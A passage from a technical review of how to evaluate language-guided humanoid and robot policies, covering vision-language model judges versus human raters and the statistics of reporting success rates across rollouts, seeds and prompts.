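Sikchi and colleagues also measured how closely each policy matched the video that RLZero had imagined for the goal. When a four-legged body had to "lie still", RLZero scored 100.22 and the baseline 9.51, yet GPT-4o preferred RLZero in only two of five comparisons. Either the judge or the imagined video was wrong, and a person could probably have determined which by watching the five pairs. To support using a model as the judge, Sikchi and colleagues cite earlier research that found up to 79.3% agreement between models and people. That is encouraging, but agreement on other material may not carry over to stick figures and robot dogs.

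Pairwise judges can also favour whichever video comes first. Randomising the order stops this bias from helping one method, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. In *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models*, Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) showed their judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, every pair in both orders. They counted a win only if it chose the same motion both times, and treated any other outcome as a tie. A judge that always picked the first video would produce only ties.

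Their prompt also has the judge describe each video before comparing them. In it, they explain that the figure starts out facing the camera, so its left side appears on the right of the image, and that it looks larger as it moves forward. They also note that the videos never show objects, so that the judge doesn't fail a tennis swing because the racket is missing.

### Averaging eight scores

Scores are more useful than pairwise choices when an evaluator wants to compare many methods or see whether all of them failed. In *TEXEDO*, Cao and colleagues average eight scores from 1 to 10 for each video, one for each combination of two models, two sets of scoring instructions and two frame counts.

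| What varies | Versions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models from different companies are less likely to share the same quirks. |
| Scoring instructions | one splits the prompt into units, the other scores five fixed categories | The result depends less on one way of scoring. |
| Frames | 8 and 16, evenly spaced | With 8 frames, the judge can miss repetitions, pacing or a change of direction. |

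Both sets of instructions tell the judge to accept the robot as a stand-in for "a person" or "the man". Otherwise it might mark down a good walk because no person appears in the video. The version based on units also says that the judge hasn't seen what happened between the frames, so a frame with both feet off the ground, for example, is no reason to reject "walking".

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that the eight scores make different ones. If each score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

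$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+7\rho}{8}}$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho=0$), the average has about a third of the error of a single score, but if $\rho=0.5$, it has three quarters. The correlation may well be high, because all eight calls use the same rendering and half of them use the same model.

Sixteen frames are also few for a long video. To count waves that each take a second, a judge needs more than two frames per second, or more than 20 for a ten-second clip. If the robot waves four times instead of three, all eight calls could miss the extra wave.

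### The main test against human choices

*NextMotionQA* includes the most informative test of how such judges compare with people. Cao and colleagues divided motions from nine text-to-motion generators into three levels of difficulty, with three generators at each level. The easiest prompts described one action, the next chained several actions, and the hardest specified what individual body parts should do at particular times. The judge was Gemini-3.1-Flash with a basic prompt and no averaging.

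Sixty people provided the human judgements. In the survey, they compared three motions for the same prompt and chose the best one based on both how well it matched the text and how natural it looked.

| | Single actions | Chained actions | Part-level detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Same choice as people | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correlation across clips | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
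| Correlation across the three generators | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

Cohen's kappa is the version of kappa for two raters, here the model judge and the human verdict. With three options, guessing would match the human verdict about a third of the time. On part-level detail, the judge matched it on 8 of 20 clips (40%), and guessing would do at least that well in about one in three such tests. So the test gives no real evidence that the judge could assess this kind of detail.

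For single actions, the judge was clearly better than chance, but 20 clips are too few to establish by how much. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is about 58% to 92%, or a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The decline from the easiest level to the hardest is probably real, but the true figure for chained actions could plausibly be closer to that of the level above or below.

The levels also used different generators, which makes the cause of the decline less certain. If the three part-level generators produced equally poor motions, people would have disagreed about which was best, and no judge could have matched them well. The results table doesn't show how often people agreed with each other at each level, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to the judge.

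Correlations across generators look better, but each is calculated from only three points. Suppose people choose three generators 10%, 44% and 46% of the time, and the judge chooses them 10%, 46% and 44% of the time. The correlation is 0.995, even though the judge got the top two in the wrong order. The 1.00 for chained actions is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would rank a fourth generator. Nor is the −0.15 evidence that the judge prefers what people dislike, because unrelated scores for three generators would usually give a correlation further from zero.

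Even high agreement between people and the judge would not have shown that the judge can tell success from failure. Both had to pick the best of three motions even if all three were wrong, and their choices were based on realism as well as how well the motion matched the text.

### Direction, timing and body parts

The rest of *NextMotionQA* helps explain the failures. Cao and colleagues gave twelve VLMs multiple-choice questions about recorded movements, where more than one answer could be right. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct set. The three commercial models averaged 73.8 on which body parts were moving but only 50.7 on the direction of travel. The freely downloadable models averaged 48.8 on body parts and 42.5 on direction.

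The front view may be part of why direction is difficult to judge. A person walking towards the camera mainly appears to get larger, which is easy to miss in a few separate frames. The prompt from Izadpanah and colleagues explains how to read such a view. This should help with no extra work, but a side view would probably help more.

The good result on body parts is consistent with the judge's failure on part-level prompts because the body-part questions were much easier. The only answer choices were the arms, legs, torso and head, so a model never had to say which arm was moving. Judging "raises the left hand, then the right" requires telling the arms apart and knowing when each one moved.

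Clip length and timing also add difficulty. The commercial models' scores fell from 73.3 on the easiest clips to 59.9 on the hardest, which were longer and often contained several actions. Many of the harder questions were about a period given in seconds, so the model first had to find that part of the clip.

In another task, the models received a caption containing mistakes. Gemini-3.1-Flash found 76.8% of the mistakes but corrected only 44.9% properly, and every other model showed a similar gap. A judge may therefore be more reliable at detecting that something is wrong than at explaining what happened instead. This is a reason to be cautious about systems that revise a reward based on a VLM's explanation. The figure for corrections is less certain because Gemini-3.1-Flash also graded the corrections, including its own.

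### Agreement on rankings, disagreement on scores

Other studies from 2026 report strong agreement between judges and people, but they tested something easier. In *Open-UniMo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash rate motions from 0 to 5 for physical plausibility, match to the text and coherence over time. For each criterion, five volunteers compared outputs for 100 examples without knowing which model had made them. Wang and colleagues then ranked the models by win rate, once using the volunteers' choices and once using the judge's scores, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

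They report high agreement for motions generated from text, and perfect agreement when the models described motions in words. The second result is statistically stronger, since two random rankings of six models would match only once in 720 times. But it concerns captions, and the ranking was fairly easy because the judge gave the three older models average scores between 1.1 and 1.4, and the three versions of Open-UniMo between 2.8 and 3.0.

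For generated motions, their results list only four models, three of them versions of Open-UniMo. With so few, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking still leaves a rank correlation of 0.8. But the judge does not seem to favour the newest version automatically. On one test of whether a motion is preserved when converted to text and back, both the judge and the volunteers ranked the full model below two simpler versions. This is decent evidence that the judge can rank models, but it doesn't show how often the judge was right about a single motion.

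Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) unintentionally show in *Unleashing Infinite Motion* that the difference matters in practice. They generated videos of a four-legged robot and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from 1 to 10 on 182 prompts. Twenty people with backgrounds in computing or robotics rated the results for 20 of those prompts, chosen at random. The table gives the average scores for how well the robot's actions matched the text.

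| Video generator | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.37 | 2.84 |
| Fine-tuned on robot videos | 7.48 | 4.51 |
| Fine-tuned, with a penalty for changes in the robot's appearance | 7.51 | 4.75 |

The judge and the people rank the three generators in the same order, and their average scores correlate at 0.996. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable proxy for human perception. But people thought the original generator mostly failed to follow the text, while the judge gave it more than 7 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, all three generators would pass on the judge's averages and fail on the human ones.

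People may rate more harshly than a model does, and a different set of prompts could shift the averages a little, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of 4.5 points. The model's scores also rose by only 0.14 points for an improvement that raised people's scores by 1.91. The model also rated the robot's shape higher than people did, giving the original generator 8.02 for keeping the body intact, while people gave it 4.64.

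Izadpanah and colleagues also found their judge too insensitive. They compared motion recovered from a video model's output with motion from the generator Kimodo. In the first experiment, both models worked from the text alone. In the second, Kimodo received five poses from the video-based motion and filled in the rest. In the third, the video model received five of Kimodo's poses. The judge compared 57 to 65 pairs in each experiment, and 43 people each compared eight or nine.

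| Experiment | Judge: video better / tie / Kimodo better | People: video better / tie / Kimodo better |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58% / 29% / 12% | 88% / 7% / 5% |
| Kimodo fills in the video's poses | 13% / 83% / 5% | 74% / 10% / 16% |
| Video model fills in Kimodo's poses | 54% / 30% / 16% | 66% / 16% / 18% |

These percentages are for match to the text. The judge favoured the same method as people every time, but in the second experiment it picked a winner in only 11 of 64 pairs. The two motions in that experiment shared five poses, so many of the sampled frames may have looked alike. The ties could also include pairs where the judge's choice changed when the order changed. People saw far fewer pairs, so part of the difference could come from which pairs they were shown. Even so, anyone relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the two methods were about equally good.

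### Newer judges and other kinds of video

The judges in these tests were smaller or older than the best models available in late 2026, so a current model may do better. *NextMotionQA* gives some reason to expect this, since the overall score rose from 20.3 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 49.8 for the largest it tested. But direction may remain a weak point for longer, because the commercial models led the downloadable ones by 25 points on body parts and by only 8 on direction.

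A judge's accuracy may depend as much on the motions it is shown as on the model used. All four comparisons with people used generated motions or generated videos. A policy in a physics engine fails in different ways, and may shuffle on its knees, vibrate, or lean on one hand to stay up. A judge that does well on smooth animations could still accept these failures, so an evaluator should test it on rollouts from the simulator being used.

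### Judging finished rollouts and rewarding new ones

A judge that works well on finished rollouts can still be a poor reward. Suppose it accepts 95% of rollouts in which the humanoid kneels and 5% of those in which it doesn't. If a policy trained on some other reward kneels in 60 rollouts out of 100, the judge will accept about 57 of the successes and 2 of the failures. The estimated success rate is then 59%, close to the true rate of 60%.

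Now suppose that another policy trains on the judge's verdicts and also kneels 60 times out of 100. Training may have steered its other 40 rollouts towards a crouch that the judge always mistakes for kneeling. The success rate based on the judge's verdicts would then be 97%. The judge is still as accurate on the original videos, but those videos don't represent what this policy does. This happened with the robot arm that earned its VLM's approval without ever fitting the nut.

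Cao and colleagues warn in *NextMotionQA* that developers could optimise a generator for the judge's approval instead of for better motion. The judge used for the published result should therefore have played no part in producing the behaviour, a condition that *TEXEDO* meets.

*Open-UniMo* shows why a separate judge is useful. Part of its training reward was the similarity between the motion and caption vectors, which is closely related to R-precision. The finished model scored 0.860 on R-precision, compared with 0.790 for an earlier generator, GoToZero. The separate VLM judge rated their match to the text at 1.99 and 1.90 out of 5, respectively. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the judge may be insensitive here too, but its scores suggest a much smaller improvement than R-precision does.

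A judge can be more or less independent. A second model from the same company may share training data with the first, and any judge loses some independence if researchers use its comments to revise the reward. A model from another company, given a different camera view, would be a better final judge, and a few human ratings would be better still.

### When a VLM judge is good enough

The practical case for these judges is strong. *TEXEDO*'s test set contains 9,116 prompts, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 76 hours to rate a single method. A program can send the same videos to a model in parallel and repeat the evaluation after every change. Researchers can then run the kind of comparison that Rocamonde and colleagues gave up because human ratings cost too much.

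A model judge also applies the same instructions to every video without fatigue. *TEXEDO* sets the temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation from the model's answers. This makes the scores easier to repeat, although the model can repeat a mistake just as consistently. The company that provides the model may withdraw it, so researchers should publish the videos along with the prompt and the model's name and version.

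The evidence supports using a VLM judge to rank clearly different methods over many prompts, particularly when each prompt describes one whole-body action. The judge can also flag obvious failures for a person to confirm. To check details such as "raises the left hand" or the order of movements, the evaluator should rely on the simulator's state or people. An average VLM score of 7 out of 10 shouldn't count as evidence of success unless people have given similar scores to the same videos.

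To use a judge for a success rate, an evaluator first has to measure its errors. People label some rollouts as successes or failures, and the judge then assesses the same ones. If it accepts a share $t$ of the true successes and a share $f$ of the failures, and later accepts a share $q$ of a new policy's rollouts, the estimated success rate is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

For example, a judge might accept 90% of the rollouts that people labelled as kneeling and 30% of the others. If it accepts 60% of the new rollouts, the estimated share that show kneeling is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. When $t$ and $f$ are close together, small errors in either one cause large errors in the estimate, so the correction is unreliable for a judge that is nearly guessing.

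The correction also assumes that the new policy fails in the same ways as the labelled ones. If the new policy has learned a crouch that looks like the intended behaviour, the judge may accept far more than 30% of its failures. People will then need to label some of the new rollouts before trusting the estimate.

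## How far can a reported success rate be trusted and compared?

Correcting for a judge's mistakes makes a success rate more accurate, but the rate still describes only the rollouts that the judge saw. A reader may also want to know whether the same training would work again, or whether it would work for another sentence. If a paper reports that a humanoid knelt in 100% of its rollouts, someone could take the figure as evidence for any of three claims:

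| Claim | What researchers have to repeat to test it |
|---|---|
| This policy kneels reliably. | rollouts of the same policy |
| This training method reliably produces policies that kneel. | training runs with different seeds |
| The method works for instructions in general. | the whole procedure, with different instructions |

### Rollouts, seeds and prompts

The kneeling policy that Rocamonde and colleagues tested succeeded in 100 of 100 rollouts. A 95% confidence interval leaves out any true rate that would make such a good result less than 2.5% likely. For $n$ successes in $n$ trials, its lower limit is therefore

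$$p_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/n}$$

With $n=100$ this is about 96%, so the policy is very reliable. The "hands on hips" policy succeeded in 64 of 100 trials, which by the same method gives a true rate between about 54% and 73%.

Both intervals assume that the rollouts are independent. If every rollout started from the same pose, and the policy and simulator were both deterministic, all 100 would be identical and amount to one trial. Luo and colleagues fixed the starting pose in their experiments. Even when the start varies a little, a perfect success rate doesn't show that the humanoid could kneel after a push.

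When researchers test a training method, their sample size is the number of training runs. Rocamonde and colleagues used two seeds for each model in their experiment on model size. If both runs with the largest model learned to kneel, the 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate starts at $0.025^{1/2}$, or about 16%. Rating more rollouts of the same two policies wouldn't raise that figure. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the LBM Team of the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per policy, task and condition, and noted that its uncertainty estimates don't cover the randomness of training.

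Luo and colleagues' results for a simulated robot arm show how much training runs can differ. Over ten seeds, their method opened a door in 40% of rollouts on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Four runs at 100% and six at 0% would produce those figures, so probably no single policy had a success rate near 40%. Each run had 30 rollouts. Treating all 300 as independent would give a confidence interval of 35% to 46% for the method's success rate, whereas counting four successful runs out of ten gives 12% to 74%.

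Jobs within a long evaluation can also be mistaken for independent trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), simulated industrial robots do one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on what the last one left behind. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or allowing for the dependence in some other way.

For a claim about instructions in general, the sample size is the number of instructions, not the number of rollouts. Rocamonde and colleagues report an average success rate of 70.5% across eight tasks. The standard error of that average would be 1.6 points if the 800 rollouts were independent samples, but it is 16 points when calculated from the differences between tasks. Even the larger figure assumes that the tasks are a random sample of instructions, whereas the researchers chose them and all eight are poses.

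If a method trains a new policy for each prompt, the variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{PS}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{PSN}$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompts, $S$ the number of training runs per prompt and $N$ the number of rollouts per run. The three $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much results vary between prompts, between training seeds and between rollouts. Adding rollouts shrinks only the last term, while adding prompts shrinks all three.

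In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) recommends testing 93 different objects to estimate the success rate on unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points. For a humanoid, testing 93 different sentences would similarly be more informative than testing one sentence 93 times.

Researchers can test a system such as *TEXEDO* on thousands of prompts without further training, because it uses the same trained networks for every sentence. But all those results come from one set of training runs, so testing more prompts doesn't show how well the system would do if someone trained it again.

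### Choosing the best run

Rocamonde and colleagues ran 100 rollouts for each task, all from one checkpoint that they had selected by its CLIP reward from four training runs, so the rollouts provide little evidence about the other three runs. If half of all runs learned to kneel, and the CLIP reward always identified a successful run when there was one, four runs would yield a kneeling policy 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a single run.

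Luo and colleagues instead always evaluated the last checkpoint. This better reflects what a user gets from one training run, but it counts a policy as a failure if it knelt successfully earlier in training and then got worse.

Results under different checkpoint rules aren't comparable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed this with two methods for learning Atari games. CURL's published results were better than those of the older method, DER, but CURL had been scored by a rule that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL's published result.

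Choosing settings by their results can also inflate a score. Luo and colleagues weighted the two parts of their reward according to how well the humanoid stood and walked. The chosen weights gave a walking score of 226.29 in the tuning experiment, against 152.32 for the next best, but the average over five seeds in the main results was 145.60. A drop like this is typical when a setting is chosen partly because of a lucky score, though other details of the two experiments may also have differed. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned their learning algorithm on kneeling, so their other tasks are a fairer test of the method. They used the first prompt they tried for every task, so they did not select prompts by their results.

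An average success rate also depends on which tasks are included. In Luo and colleagues' main results for the robot arm, which cover ten tasks, policies trained with their diffusion reward averaged 50.6% and those trained with the CLIP reward averaged 25.0%. An appendix adds two tasks that no method solved, which lowers the averages to 42.2% and 20.8%. It also reports a policy trained without either text-based reward, using only a success signal that the other policies had also received. That policy averaged 50.6% over all twelve tasks, higher than the policies trained with either text-based reward.

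Selected videos can be the most misleading evidence, because a policy that succeeds in only one rollout out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten recordings.

### Why kneeling succeeded in one study and failed in another

Using the same CLIP model, Rocamonde and colleagues achieved 100% success at kneeling, while Luo and colleagues obtained a policy that most of their viewers rejected. The two experiments differed in almost every other way.

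| | Rocamonde and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | "a person kneeling" |
| Body | MuJoCo's Humanoid-v4 | the DeepMind Control Suite's humanoid |
| Picture | more realistic colours, fixed camera angled down | green grass and blue sky |
| Learning algorithm | SAC, with settings tuned on kneeling | TD-MPC, with its default settings |
| Training | 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 | 2 million steps, in episodes of 300 |
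| Policy evaluated | highest CLIP reward over four seeds | last checkpoint |
| Evidence | 100 rollouts | one video |
| Judge | one of the researchers | majority of 25 paid viewers |
| Criterion | both knees on the floor for at least half of the steps | the video "sufficiently" matches the prompt |

Each study has one result for kneeling, so nobody can tell which of these differences mattered. Chance alone could also explain the conflict. If half of all runs learned to kneel in both set-ups, there would be about a 47% chance that the best of four runs would succeed and a single run would fail.

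The shorter training is a plausible cause of the rejection, since the policy may not have had time to learn. The scenery is another, given how much the colours mattered in Rocamonde and colleagues' own experiment. A stricter criterion probably isn't the reason, because the same viewers accepted another policy that knelt on only one knee, though the vote may have been close.

The easiest next step would be to have the same people judge videos from both studies using one written criterion. If the results still conflicted, computing the CLIP reward for a correct kneeling pose would help distinguish reward hacking from failed learning. If learning had failed, researchers would need to train for longer, with several seeds. If the reward was the problem, they could change the scenery or the prompt and recompute the scores without any training.

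Luo and colleagues' own comparison of the two rewards is fairer, because both policies used the same body, algorithm and length of training. But they warn that repeating their method with the same prompt can produce different behaviour, so one video per method can't show which reward produces kneeling more reliably.

### Telling two results apart

The table lists the vote counts that fit the published percentages for Luo and colleagues' comparisons of naturalness. The last column shows how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if viewers had no preference.

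| Prompt | Preferred the diffusion policy | Votes that fit | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person in lotus position" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 0.31 |
| "a person doing splits" | 62.5% | 15 of 24 | 0.31 |
| "a person kneeling" | 70.8% | 17 of 24 | 0.06 |
| "a dog walking" | 76.0% | 19 of 25 | 0.01 |
| "a person walking" | 84.0% | 21 of 25 | 0.001 |
| "a dog standing" | 87.5% | 21 of 24 | 0.0003 |

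The study had 25 participants, but 25 votes can't produce a result of 62.5%, so one vote is probably missing from some of the comparisons. If the result was 15 votes out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true preference is 41% to 81%, which includes 50%, or no preference. For the standing dog, the interval is 68% to 97%.

Making six comparisons also raises the chance that one of them looks convincing by luck. The LBM Team handles this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.008, and only the results for the walking person and the standing dog meet it. Even these two results apply only to particular pairs of videos, so they don't show that the method as a whole produces more natural movement.

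According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This allows a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

*PhAIL* (2026) examined 13 recent papers on real robots and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) found that small samples could reverse the apparent ranking of two robots, so it also reports the smallest difference that its trials could reliably detect. For opening drawers, this was 23 points, just below the 24-point difference between the robots.

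Those figures are for physical robots, where a person has to reset every trial. A simulator can run hundreds of rollouts unattended, so studies of simulated humanoids have little reason to use only 20. Training runs and human ratings are the expensive parts.

A simulator also makes it easy to start both policies from the same state. Suppose two policies attempt the same 100 starts. Both succeed on 60 and both fail on 20, while policy A alone succeeds on 16 and policy B alone on 4. Their success rates are 76% and 64%. If the two sets of rollouts were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With matched starts, only the 20 starts on which the policies disagree affect the comparison, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference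 if the policies disagree on 30% of starts.

Adding a few trials after an unclear result and testing again invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because each repeat is another chance to get a significant result by luck, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They designed a test that lets the evaluator check after every trial, up to a limit set in advance. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

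A later test also works with partial scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with $X_0=1$ and update it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left(1+\xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right)$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores from 0 to 1, and $\xi_{n-1}$ is a weight from 0 to 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. This takes at least six pairs, because the weight starts at 0 and $X$ can at most double with each later pair. The test needed up to 70% fewer trials than a conventional test with a fixed number of trials.

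For kneeling, the score could be the share of timesteps in which both knees are on the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues' rater already recorded this in increments of 25%, so the test would suit their labels well. A person would also have to watch fewer videos.

### When only a few training runs are possible

Researchers can rarely complete 100 training runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 per task were common, and their advice is meant for studies of that size. They mainly recommend publishing intervals instead of bare averages. To compute an interval with a method called the stratified bootstrap, a program draws runs at random from each task's results, allowing repeats, and calculates the average. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. When Agarwal and colleagues tested this method on 26 games, it worked well with ten runs per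 game, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

Ten runs of a single task may not be enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs of a simple navigation task, and four of them missed the average estimated from 250 runs. In this example, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 gave an accurate average. Abuelsamen recommends using at least three seeds when reporting training cost, and presenting results from three seeds as a range rather than an interval.

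The bootstrap also fails when every run succeeds. If two runs out of two learn to kneel, every random draw contains only successes, and the interval is 100% to 100%. The formula used for the kneeling policy gives a lower limit of 16%, and the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen uses for success rates, gives 34%. With so few runs, the interval depends heavily on the method, so a paper should name the one it used.

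Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This prevents one extreme run from dominating the result, but it works badly for behaviour that each run either learns fully or not at all. If two runs out of eight learn to kneel, the interquartile mean is 0%, and if six do, it is 100%. They also suggest graphing the share of runs above each score, which would show both cases correctly. For a few seeds, a list of every run's success rate gives the same information.

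These precautions can change conclusions. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of Luo and colleagues' humanoid, and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. Using the same fixed seeds for every method doesn't make a comparison reliable, because those seeds may favour one method.

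### What a report has to state

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) wrote the guidance in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* for physical robots, but they say it also applies to simulation. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criterion in advance, that a blind, independent judge apply it, and that the evaluator alternate between the policies being compared.

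A reported success rate needs as much detail about the test conditions as about the success criterion. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 after the researchers reorganised the lab, although the shirt started in the same positions. In a simulator, a new version of the physics engine or different lighting could have a similar effect on a policy that relies on images.

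Time limits can also affect success rates. The LBM Team's robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, where the task should have been easier. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation. Success criteria matter too. After the SIMA Team made its tests stricter for *SIMA 2*, the older agent's success rate fell, so its old and new figures aren't comparable.

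For others to repeat the evaluation of a language-guided humanoid, a report needs to state:

- the exact instruction, the success criterion, the time limit and how long the behaviour has to last
- the body, the simulator and its version, the starting poses, and the scenery and camera if the reward or the judge uses images
- the reward's code or model version, the learning algorithm, the length of training, and which tasks the researchers used for tuning
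- the number of training runs, the result of each one, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- every instruction the researchers tried, including the failures, and how they chose them
- the number of rollouts per policy, the number of successes, and the method used to compute any interval
- who or what judged the rollouts, and what the judge knew about them
- how the failures looked and how often each kind occurred

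Descriptions of failures are useful even when success rates are almost equal. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. When one policy failed, it usually had not grasped the bar or had dropped it too soon. The other always picked up the bar, but in its failed attempts it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Similarly, a policy that falls over while kneeling down and one that settles into a crouch could have the same success rate, but the crouching policy is more likely to need a better reward.
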